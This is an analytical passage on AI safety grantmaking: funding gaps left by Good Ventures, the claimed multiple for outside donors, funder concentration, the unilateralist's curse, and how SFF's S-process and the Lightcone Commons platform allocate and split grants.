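In early 2025, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) concluded that technical safety research was limited more by money and people than by a lack of useful approaches. It says its technical team then increased giving from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, after what it calls a slow start. If its figures all use the same definitions, technical research grew from 27 to 45 percent of its spending on technical safety, security and field-building.

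AISTOF moved earlier. JueYan Zhang, a former BlackRock fund manager, founded it in 2023 to fill urgent gaps quickly. Manifund's database lists $47 million in total giving, including $15 million in 2025 and $25 million in 2026, which leaves only about $7 million before 2025. These estimates are rough, and not all the money went to technical work. But Open Philanthropy's technical team increased its annual giving by $111 million once it changed its mind, so AISTOF, with its much smaller budget, can have filled only a small part of the gap left by the largest funder's mistake.

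#### Digital minds

In 2024, Good Ventures stopped funding several areas, including digital minds, the study of whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally and how people should treat them if so. Longview now has a private fund for this work, open to donors giving more than $100,000, though by November 2026 its website no longer had a working page for the fund. Macroscopic also lists AI welfare among its priorities. Neither publishes how much it gives to the area, so it is unclear how much of Good Ventures' funding they have replaced.

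Donors also disagree about whether the gap needs filling. A commenter on Longview's announcement endorsed its Frontier AI Fund but was only barely positive about its digital minds fund. The commenter feared that the digital minds fund would draw attention to whether current AI systems are conscious, and thought it more important to ask what kinds of minds will exist in the far future. The fund's manager replied that influencing the long-term future was also the fund's main goal, and that broad empirical and philosophical research and field-building were among the best ways to pursue it. Preventing an AI takeover gets less weight in the fund's decisions, so a donor who cares only about takeover could accept the manager's argument and still see no gap to fill.

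Good Ventures' withdrawal matters more if other donors rarely step in. One critic estimated in late 2024 that Good Ventures supplied at least 95 percent of the money Open Philanthropy influenced, and that most grants it declined never found another funder. Open Philanthropy staff said the 95 percent figure was wrong, particularly for AI governance. Coefficient Giving's later totals imply that other donors supplied about 15 percent of the money it directed across all causes in 2024 and about 20 percent in 2025. But these totals include money that donors might have given anyway, which the critic wanted to exclude.

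#### Conservative policy groups

Around the same time, Open Philanthropy staff said that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some right-of-center AI policy advocacy. They had been recommending such groups to other donors, and said millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available. They thought promising groups were scarcer than money, because years of searching had turned up only a few.

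The critic disagreed, arguing that if the largest funder is closed to a kind of work, people may not start organizations that do it, and those who do may not think to contact Open Philanthropy. Both accounts could be right. A search may find few groups because potential founders expected no funding, so finding few doesn't establish that money is plentiful. A public promise from another donor to fund several new groups for three years would be a better test of that explanation than a longer search.

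In October 2025, Coefficient Giving still cited conservative groups as its example of outstanding work that Good Ventures might not fund. So at least some of this gap has lasted, even though Coefficient Giving, which advises the largest funder, considers the work valuable and has tried to find other donors for it.

### The claim that outside donors can do two to five times as much good

Coefficient Giving claimed in 2025 that outside donors can typically do two to five times as much good per dollar as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants, and it gave four reasons. Good Ventures chooses not to fund some good opportunities, and some grantees need a wider mix of donors. New funders can also notice what a dominant funder misses. The whole field has too little money, so even well-known projects can use more.

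The last reason can't explain a difference between donors, so the multiple has to come from the other three. If the field were short of money but evenly funded, another dollar would do the same amount of good whether it came from Good Ventures or another donor.

Suppose two kinds of work are equally important, but Good Ventures can fund only one of them. The kind it can fund has $90 million, and the other has $30 million. If the good that each does rises with the logarithm of its funding, the value of another dollar is inversely proportional to the money already there, so a dollar does three times as much good in the kind Good Ventures can't fund. If all the money could move, $30 million would shift to that kind, and both would have $60 million. The multiple is therefore a sign of imbalance, and it can arise from diminishing returns without complementarity. Under the weakest-link rule, the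 imbalance would matter more because the extra money for the better-funded kind would achieve nothing.

Coefficient Giving tries to equalize marginal returns within its own portfolio, so that the last dollar does about as much good in one area as in another. It can't do the same across funders whose money comes with different restrictions. In this example, another donor has to pay. Better information would not solve the problem, because Good Ventures may know exactly where the shortage is.

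The multiple could be as high as two to five for other reasons too. A small donor can pick the best few grants from a list, while Good Ventures' marginal grant is by definition among the least valuable it makes. Comparing the two is fair only if Good Ventures would not have funded the small donor's picks anyway. Share caps may also account for some of the multiple. Coefficient Giving has not published the calculation, so the exact range is less certain than the general point.

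The multiple can also change quickly. In the example, if outside donors gave another $60 million to the closed kind of work, its funding would rise to $90 million and the multiple would fall from three to one. If Good Ventures instead doubled its own spending to $180 million while the closed kind stayed at $30 million, the multiple would rise to six.

By Manifund's figures, Coefficient Giving will give about 2.4 times as much to AI safety in 2026 as in 2025, and other funders together will give about 5.4 times as much. If all of the other funders' money went to work that Good Ventures avoids, a multiple of two to five would fall to roughly one to two, but much of it will go to technical research and other work that Good Ventures can fund itself. An outside donor who relies on the 2025 figure should therefore ask what the next grant on the list would be today, and who else is considering it.

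### Money from AI company shareholders

Much more money may soon come from people who own shares in Anthropic and OpenAI. Lewars, the donor adviser who wants more large funders, puts the potential windfall at $37 billion or more. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next $40 billion a year depended on two stock market listings. Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, according to the Associated Press.

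These figures are far apart because one is a total and the other an annual amount, and no one has committed to giving either amount. Even so, $40 billion a year would be more than 20 times what Manifund expects its listed funders to give in 2026. But the donors will also support other causes, and shares can lose much of their value before anyone sells them.

Coefficient Giving expects this money and is still increasing its own spending, though a funder in its position could reasonably hold back and let the new donors pay. It is spending faster partly because organizations need time to hire and plan, so it thinks a dollar received today is worth more than one received in two years. On this view, present and future grants are complements, because a later donor can expand a small security organization that is funded now but may have to spend years creating one if none exists.

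One advantage of funding safety work with AI shares is that they are likely to be worth most when AI companies are growing fastest, which may also be when safety work is most urgent. But it would leave several funders exposed to the same fall in prices. The OpenAI Foundation's $167 billion consists of OpenAI shares and rights to more of them.

A group that investigates AI companies may lose credibility if those companies' shareholders pay its salaries. Under its current policy, Astralis would have to refuse a gift from an Anthropic employee. If independent oversight of companies is necessary for AI safety, it could continue to lack money it can accept while technical research has more than it can use. Donors with no connection to AI companies could then do the most good by concentrating on oversight, even if they consider technical research equally important.

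### One dominant funder or several

Lewars would rather have two funders the size of Coefficient Giving than one twice as big. People in separate organizations are more likely to catch each other's mistakes than colleagues in the same office. One organization is also unlikely to be equally good at judging grants of $100,000 and $100 million. And a dominant funder influences which projects exist, because people tend to propose what they think it will support.

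The delay in expanding technical safety work supports Lewars's argument, because a second funder of similar size might have expanded it a year or two earlier. The delay also suggests that adding many small funders would not be enough, since AISTOF acted early but had little money.

One way economists measure concentration is to square each funder's share of the total, add the results, and divide 1 by the sum. This gives the number of equal-sized funders that would be equally concentrated. On Manifund's figures, that number was about 1.8 in 2025 and will be about 3.0 in 2026, or about 2.3 if the more cautious amounts above are right. This calculation treats Moskovitz's money in SFF as independent, so it somewhat overstates the number of separate sources.

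#### Grantmakers and growth

The most practical objection is that experienced grantmakers are scarce. In the spring of 2026, Coefficient Giving expected a newly hired AI grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. When it hired one person fewer, the money that person would have moved usually went unspent for another year. A new foundation that recruited staff from Coefficient Giving would add another decision-maker but might not increase the amount grantees receive.

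A skeptical commenter pointed out that SFF moves millions of dollars on the advice of part-time evaluators who study applications for a month or two. The commenter also named five well-known organizations that could each use another $10 million. Coefficient Giving's staff replied that such organizations may want money from other donors, may be waiting for a review, or may have plans that fall below its standard. They added that finding a founder for an organization that doesn't exist yet takes much longer than judging an application. New funders could therefore rely on part-time evaluators to support existing groups, but would find it harder to fund approaches that hardly any groups pursue.

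Manifund's rough staff counts and 2026 forecasts give little sign that large organizations are more efficient. If the forecasts are right, Coefficient Giving will move about $13 million per person working on AI safety, Longview about $11 million, Macroscopic about $9 million and Astralis about $8 million, while AISTOF will move about $40 million with roughly one person. The comparison doesn't account for grant quality or the work each grant took, so it is weak evidence either way.

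Lewars doubts that any large grantmaker can more than double its giving in a year, and argues that new money beyond that would wait in a queue. Coefficient Giving is on track to nearly triple its commitments to technical safety, security and field-building in 2026, partly by requiring fewer approvals and making larger grants. This shows that a single program can grow faster than Lewars's limit, but not that the whole organization can. A few very large grants may also be easier to add than hundreds of smaller ones.

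Lewars concedes that having more funders has several drawbacks. New foundations would probably make worse grants at first, and if they hired from the same small community, they might share Coefficient Giving's blind spots. Two funders might also make large grants to the same organization without knowing about each other's. Such duplication is especially wasteful if routes are complements.

#### The unilateralist's curse

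A more serious objection applies to projects that could do harm, such as research that reveals how to build a dangerous system, or a campaign that turns politicians against AI safety. If several funders could each fund such a project alone, it goes ahead as soon as the most optimistic one approves it, even if all the others think it is a mistake. This problem is called the *unilateralist's curse*, and it grows with the number of funders because the chance that at least one misjudges the project increases.

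Suppose each funder independently has a 10 percent chance of approving a harmful project and a 60 percent chance of approving a good one.

| Who decides | Chance that the harmful project gets funded | Chance that the good project gets funded |
|---|---|---|
| One funder | 10% | 60% |
| Five funders, each free to act alone | 41% | 99% |
| Fifteen funders, each free to act alone | 79% | nearly 100% |
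| Five funders, by majority vote | 1% | 68% |

When more funders act independently, both good and harmful projects are more likely to be funded. For most grants, such as a salary for a junior researcher, the worst likely outcome is some wasted money, so the extra chances for good projects are worth having. For the few projects that could cause serious damage, a rise in the chance of funding from 10 to 41 percent may be unacceptable.

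Lewars replies that there would be fewer than fifteen new large funders, and that a small group of professional funders is safer than hundreds of individual ones. The table only partly supports this, because fifteen funders who never consult each other would do badly. Lewars's better argument is that a single dominant funder can also make a harmful grant, and has no peer to talk it out of the mistake. The paper that introduced the curse recommended that people in this position share information and defer to the group, not that they give one of them all the power.

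In the last row, five funders who vote on a risky project do better than one funder on both counts. The improvement would be smaller if they shared staff, advisers and assumptions, because they would tend to make the same mistakes. Voting on every grant would be slow and would lose much of the benefit of having several funders, since the good project's chance of being funded falls from 99 to 68 percent. It makes more sense to vote only on projects that at least one funder considers dangerous. For this to work, a funder has to tell the others about such a project before paying for it and accept being outvoted.

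## Joint grant rounds with several funders

A joint grant round lets funders coordinate without voting on each grant. They consider the same applications at the same time, and software works out who pays for what, while each funder keeps control of its own money. AI safety has two main systems of this kind. The older is the *S-process*, the grant procedure of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). The newer is a platform that Oliver Habryka, head of the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, announced in July 2026 in *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026). Habryka's team helped build the software for the S-process, and the two systems work similarly.

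### How the S-process works

The "S" in "S-Process" stands for simulation, because funders and evaluators can try out many ways of delegating the money before anyone commits it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes a round with twelve evaluators, whom SFF calls Recommenders, and one funder, Jaan Tallinn.

Applicants fill in one form, which also enters them for a *speculation grant*, a quick grant that a single person can make from a budget set aside for the purpose. Under the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 rules, only applicants who receive a speculation grant are guaranteed a place in the main round, though evaluators can add others they agree to evaluate.

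A speculation grant works as an advance on the amount a round later recommends. In 2025, the round recommended $548,000 for the AI testing group METR, which had already won $120,000 through a speculation grant, so the round added the remaining $428,000. The Center for AI Safety had already won about $434,000 and kept all of it, although the round recommended only $289,000.

Evaluators then draw a curve for each application, showing how much good the next dollar would do at each level of funding. They discuss the applications and revise their curves. Finally, the software has them take turns, with each giving a little money to whichever application they value most at that point.

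Suppose two evaluators, Ann and Ben, each allocate $300,000 in steps of $100,000. The table shows how much each values the first, second and third $100,000 given to each of three applicants.

| Evaluator | Alignment lab | Policy group | Security project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10, 6, 2 | 7, 4, 1 | 3, 1, 0 |
| Ben | 2, 1, 0 | 8, 3, 1 | 9, 5, 2 |

Ann gives her first $100,000 to the alignment lab, and Ben gives his to the security project. Ann then gives the policy group its first $100,000, which she values at 7. Ben valued that grant at 8, but Ann has now made it, and he values the group's second $100,000 at only 3, so he gives another $100,000 to the security project. On their last turns, Ann gives to the lab again and Ben gives to the policy group, so each applicant ends up with $200,000.

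Nobody pays for the same thing twice, but Ben gained by ranking the policy group second because Ann funded it first. This gives evaluators some reason to rank popular projects lower than they should.

The funder draws similar curves for the evaluators to show how much money to entrust to each. In 2025, the software also averaged everyone's curves to create an artificial evaluator, which directed $3.58 million. Tallinn could adjust the results at the end, and could also make grants that the process had not recommended.

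The procedure favors projects that at least one evaluator is excited about over projects that everyone mildly likes. SFF marks recommendations that evaluators have publicly disowned, but it doesn't remove them. In 2025, the company Ovelle Bio was recommended for $667,000 although at least two evaluators had disowned the grant. The procedure helps unusual projects but gives little protection against the unilateralist's curse.

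### Matching pledges

In 2025, SFF began offering some of its money as matching pledges, which an organization can collect only by raising money from other donors. The organization chooses the deadline and the match rate, from 25 cents to $4 for each outside dollar.

The 29 pledges that the Survival and Flourishing Fund listed that year were worth $8.83 million. To collect all of it, the organizations would have to raise about $15.4 million from others. Most chose a one-to-one match, but the four that chose the lowest rate would have to raise about $9.1 million of that total. GovAI, for example, would have to raise about $2.8 million to collect its full $696,000.

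The software raised the ratings of applicants who accepted a pledge, to reflect the good that the outside money would do. This makes sense if the pledge brings in new donations, but an organization that would have raised the money anyway gets the same boost, so the program partly rewards organizations for already having donors. A group working on a neglected approach can choose a high match rate to make its pledge easier to collect, but presumably its rating then rises by less.

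The pledges also don't depend on how much funding other routes receive, so a popular alignment group can collect its full match while security work is underfunded. Lightcone Commons gives matches no special treatment. Its evaluators judge whether a proposed match makes a grant more worthwhile.

### The 2026 round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million across all of its 2026 rounds when Tallinn was the only funder it had named. It later recommended about $63 million in the main round alone, with $34.1 million from Tallinn and $29.0 million from Dustin Moskovitz. Tallinn had been the only funder in 2024 and 2025, but SFF's announcement for 2023 refers to several funders, so the 2026 arrangement was not entirely new.

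In the standard model of giving, Moskovitz's money should have led Tallinn to give less. There is no clear sign that it did, since the 2025 round recommended $34.3 million from Tallinn, almost the same amount as in 2026. But an evaluator who took part in the 2026 round and earlier ones thought the opportunities had become much better, so Tallinn might have given more without Moskovitz.

A second funder also makes the round less dependent on one person's decisions, but perhaps not much safer financially. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that both men's wealth depends heavily on AI. Chen asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose something like 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter reported that the AI model Claude had estimated the chance at 10 percent, and the commenter would have guessed higher.

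The main complaint about how SFF ran the round was that evaluators had too much to read. SFF asks evaluators for about 30 hours of work, which is about nine minutes for each of the more than 200 applications that remained after the first filter. One evaluator who regularly spends much longer than 30 hours thought well of the process overall, but said it was clearly breaking down and blamed a requirement to go through all the applications several times.

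Habryka also criticized SFF's rules as too rigid, saying that it required applicants to have speculation grants and made evaluators use a fixed rubric. People involved in running the process replied that evaluators could let in applicants without a speculation grant. They thought the rubric was probably a checklist that an AI tool used to suggest improvements to evaluators' notes. Habryka then softened his criticism about speculation grants and withdrew the one about the rubric.

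Workload seems to be the more serious problem for complementary routes. Judging whether one application makes another more valuable takes longer than judging each separately, and nine minutes is hardly enough even to judge them separately.

### How Lightcone Commons works

Each funder on Lightcone Commons submits a *funding order*. A funder might direct money to project Alpha until another dollar there does no more good than a dollar for project Beta, then to both until a third project looks as good. Funders can also rank evaluators in this way and let them choose the projects. Funders see all the applications and almost all the evaluations before committing any money.

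At the end of a round, the funders lock in their budgets and orders. If one makes a change, the others can respond, and the round closes only when every funder has approved its own final list of grants. If the funders keep responding to each other's changes without settling, Habryka can arrange a compromise or remove a funder. Funders then have two months to pay, and the platform permanently bars any that don't.

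Under this approval rule, a funder can refuse to approve its own list, but it can't veto another funder's grant, even if it considers the project dangerous. The first funder can only argue against the project, which gives the other a chance to reconsider. Lightcone Infrastructure may refuse to send a grant through its own legal entities, but the funder can still pay the grantee directly.

The platform plans to hold a round every three months. For projects that can't wait, a funder can give someone a budget for immediate grants. If that person gives a project $10,000 and the next round also funds it, the first $10,000 from the round refills the budget. Like a speculation grant, this lets a project start before the larger funders have decided.

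In July, the list of funders for the first round was still tentative.

| Funder | Planned amount ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | 10 |
| Dustin Moskovitz | about 5 |
| Two anonymous donors | at least 3 and at least 2 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | about 2 |
| ARM Fund | about 2 |
| Two smaller donors | about 0.3 together |

Tallinn's $10 million was conditional on the other funders giving $10 million. This is the conditional pledge from the earlier models, applied to a whole round instead of one project. The others had about $14.3 million on the list, enough to meet the condition. Without Moskovitz they would have had $9.3 million, so only Moskovitz could have made the condition fail by withdrawing alone.

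The pledge may have added less to total giving than these numbers suggest. The Long-Term Future Fund and the ARM Fund already gave mainly to AI safety, so their money could count toward the condition even if they would have given it to similar projects anyway. The condition also covered only the total, so the other funders could have met it by putting everything into one route.

Habryka expected the first round of Lightcone Commons to distribute $15 million to $25 million, and the grants for that round had been decided by November. Manifund estimates that the platform will account for about $45 million in 2026, nearly twice the total in the July list. The second round was not due to finish until January 2027, so if the estimate is right, the first round probably attracted much more money than Habryka expected.

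### Splitting the bill

According to Lightcone Commons, donors want to be the last to fund a good charity, whereas investors want to be the first to fund a good company. If others pay for the charity, a donor has more money left for projects that only that donor values. The platform therefore makes funders who want the same project share its cost in proportion to how much each is giving in the round.

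For example, suppose one funder has $3 million and another has $1 million. The first wants a project to get $100,000 and the second wants it to get $150,000. They split the first $100,000 three to one, so the first funder pays $75,000 and the second pays $25,000. The second then pays the remaining $50,000 alone, so each funder pays $75,000 in total.

| What the funders do | First funder pays | Second funder pays | Project receives |
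|---|---|---|---|
| Both list the project honestly | $75,000 | $75,000 | $150,000 |
| First funder hides its interest | $0 | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Second funder hides its interest, then gives outside the round | $100,000 | $50,000 | $150,000 |

The first funder saves $75,000 by leaving the project off its list, and the project is still fully funded. The second can save $25,000 by keeping quiet, letting the first pay $100,000, and adding the last $50,000 after the round.

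Supporters of the platform reply that funders can't game it without others noticing. This is convincing when a funder removes a project from its list after seeing that someone else will pay, or funds it soon after the round. But a funder that claims from the start to be unsure about a project is harder to catch, because other funders can see its list but not its real opinion. The platform bars funders that don't pay what they committed, but it has no stated penalty for hiding an interest. Fear of a bad reputation might be enough to deter funders from doing so, since there are fewer than ten of them and most may meet again three months later.

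Hiding also carries some risk. If the second funder suspects that the first is hiding something, it can lower its own contribution, and the project may end up with less than either wanted. Both might then have done better by being honest.

A funder can also lower its share legally by bringing less money to the round. Suppose the first funder in the example planned to spend $2 million on projects that no other funder wants. If it makes those grants outside the round, it has only $1 million in the round, so it pays half of the shared $100,000 instead of three quarters. It saves $25,000 on this project and similar amounts on others. It also avoids up to $100,000 in fees, because the platform charges 3 percent and evaluators get another 2 percent, with discounts for large funders.

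Open Philanthropy's fair-share calculation was harder to manipulate in this way because it used all the money a funder had available for such work. A platform can't easily find out that total, but it can observe how much each funder brings to the round. Lightcone Commons describes its rule as good enough, not perfect.

These shares depend only on the funders' budgets, unlike the prices in a Lindahl equilibrium, so the two funders still disagree about the last $50,000.

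### Separate value curves and complementary routes

Neither system seems to have a way to record complementarity between routes. In the S-process, evaluators draw a separate curve for each application. The curve shows how the value of the next dollar changes as that application gets more money, but not how it changes when a different application gets more.

The advice to applicants in Lightcone Commons' *Apply* suggests that the newer platform has the same limit. An organization can submit several applications only if it could carry out all of them together. If two were incompatible, different funders might each choose one, and the platform would have no way to resolve the conflict. It probably can't account for projects that depend on each other either.

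In the earlier example where two routes must both succeed, a $50 million gift to A lowered the value of the next million for A from 0.25 percentage points to 0.11 and raised it for B from 0.25 to 0.33. If each route were a single application, the software would move along A's curve to 0.11 after the gift, but it would keep B at 0.25 until somebody revised B's curve.

The software would still rank B above A, so diminishing returns alone would send the next dollar to the better of the two. But if a biosecurity project could add 0.30 points with the same money, the software would wrongly fund it ahead of B.

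The problem is worse when a route contains several projects, because a gift to one alignment lab doesn't lower the recorded value of another. Suppose the weakest-link rule holds, three alignment labs can each use $5 million, and one security group can use $10 million. One evaluator wants to balance the routes and gives $5 million to one lab and $5 million to the security group. Another evaluator prefers alignment and gives $5 million to each of the other two labs.

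| Stage | Alignment ($ million) | Security ($ million) | Level of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original choices | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| First evaluator moves $5 million to security | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The first evaluator can't tell from any of the curves that the money should move, so they have to notice that alignment already has plenty and then revise their evaluation. If they do, the level of safety doubles without any new money.

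#### Whether revision is enough

Both systems give people a chance to notice what others plan and adjust. SFF's evaluators can change their curves after talking to each other, and funders can adjust the final grants. Lightcone Commons goes further by letting every funder respond whenever another changes its plans. This is close to the turn-taking model for fixed budgets, with the advantage that funders can reallocate money before anyone has paid it out.

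Evaluators may limit how well joint rounds work. A round with 200 applications has 19,900 possible pairs, and nobody can consider how each pair interacts. One SFF evaluator complained of already having to fit too many conflicting considerations into a single number for the value of a dollar.

Lightcone Commons reduces the workload by letting evaluators ignore applications outside their expertise. An alignment specialist will probably judge alignment labs better as a result, but may never learn that security is behind. The funder then has to balance the routes by deciding how much money to give each specialist. Habryka recommends about 10 hours of reading for a funder who doesn't already trust an evaluator, and 2 to 3 hours is enough for one who brings their own evaluator. A funder can compare a few routes in that time, but only if somebody has collected the totals.

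Evaluators' pay also slightly discourages balance between fields. If an evaluator advises a funder to send $1 million to a different specialist because their own field has enough money, they give up $20,000 in fees. Most would probably give honest advice anyway, since funders may stop trusting one who doesn't. A flat fee would remove the conflict, but it would also pay evaluators whom no funder wanted to follow.

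Shared evaluations help more directly because funders can see which projects the others find promising. The platform also imports applications from Manifund and other grantmakers. This helps funders find neglected projects and avoid accidentally supporting the same one. But evaluators can limit who sees their evaluations, and they may most want to do so for sensitive security projects.

#### Whether tracks are enough

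A funder could protect a neglected route by reserving money for it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has a main track and two smaller ones, for fairness and for freedom, each with its own evaluators. In practice, these tracks work differently from such reserves, although they look similar. The table compares SFF's estimates for 2025 with what the evaluators in each track recommended.

| Track | Estimate ($ million) | Recommended ($ million) |
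|---|---|---|
| Main | 6–12 | 15.0 |
| Freedom | 2–4 | 14.0 |
| Fairness | 2–4 | 1.8 |

The freedom evaluators recommended at least three times what SFF had estimated, and the fairness evaluators recommended less than the lowest estimate. Tallinn could decide how much to trust each evaluator, so the estimates weren't binding.

Evaluators also recommended money for applications outside their own tracks. Applications that had asked to be considered for the freedom track received $11.8 million, at least $2.2 million less than the freedom evaluators recommended. The tracks therefore gave more influence to evaluators with different values, but they didn't reserve money for particular kinds of work. Under the *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*, evaluators in all three tracks again consider every eligible application in the main round.

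The freedom and fairness tracks also do not correspond to routes. An alignment lab and a security group might both serve freedom, so even a strict budget for each track would not keep alignment and security work in balance. Totals by cause are also too broad to show that balance. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* finds that 86 percent of the money went to AI and 7 percent to biosecurity, but the 86 percent could be almost any mix of technical work, security and governance.

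Lightcone Commons has no separate tracks, but outside sponsors can encourage applications on a theme. For example, applications made through the Epistemics Fund, which the nonprofit Ought sponsors, also enter the standard round (Lightcone Commons, *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*). A similar fund for security could attract more applicants, which would help if too few security projects are applying, but it would not guarantee them money from the other funders.

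#### Where the next dollar would go

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) recommends grants beyond what Tallinn paid for. One scenario adds $5 million to the budget. These recommendations could be more useful to outside donors than SFF's tracks because they show which projects the evaluators would have supported next.

The list has the same limit as the curves behind it. If donors follow it and give the whole $5 million to alignment, the recommended security grants don't move up. SFF would have to ask the evaluators again to update the recommendations.

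An organizer could improve on this without asking about thousands of pairs. Five routes make only ten pairs, so evaluators could say roughly how much money each route should have relative to the others. The software could then show the expected total for each route, including money from outside the round, and warn funders when one is far behind. Funders would still have to agree on what a dollar buys in each route and which projects belong to which route, but even a rough warning would have shown them the 15-to-5 split in the example.

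### Pooled funds and co-funded calls

In a pooled fund, donors let managers choose the grants. The managers can see the whole portfolio and move money to a route that is behind without waiting for every donor to approve. Bound intermediaries had a similar advantage in laboratory experiments, though the players all agreed on which projects were best.

Lightcone Commons lets funders choose how much of this control to give up. A funder can follow one evaluator completely, which is much like giving to a pooled fund, or choose every grant itself. Habryka suggests about 50 hours of work for the second option. Pooled funds can also take part as funders. The Long-Term Future Fund and the ARM Fund were on the list for the first round, and their staff were among the evaluators.

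In a co-funded call, several funders agree on a topic and invite applications. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals*, for example, offers $10 million on behalf of ten philanthropies for community-led work on AI in education, the economy and the arts. The Alignment Project, led by the UK's AI Security Institute, combines government, company and philanthropic support for alignment research.

A joint grant round makes free-riding harder if each funder commits a definite amount before applications open. It also gives researchers one place to apply. But because the round's topic is fixed, funders can't use it to respond if another area of safety work falls behind. If an alignment round attracts too few good applicants, the funders can leave money unspent or lower their standards, but they can't easily pay for a data center's security instead.

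A co-funded call seems best when funders already agree that a route is short of money. A joint round is more flexible when they disagree about the routes or expect priorities to change. Funders could also combine the two approaches by holding a joint round first, then opening a call for any route that still has a large funding gap. If the gap exists because there are too few good projects, the call could offer money to start new organizations, which neither evaluators' curves nor a bill-splitting rule can do.
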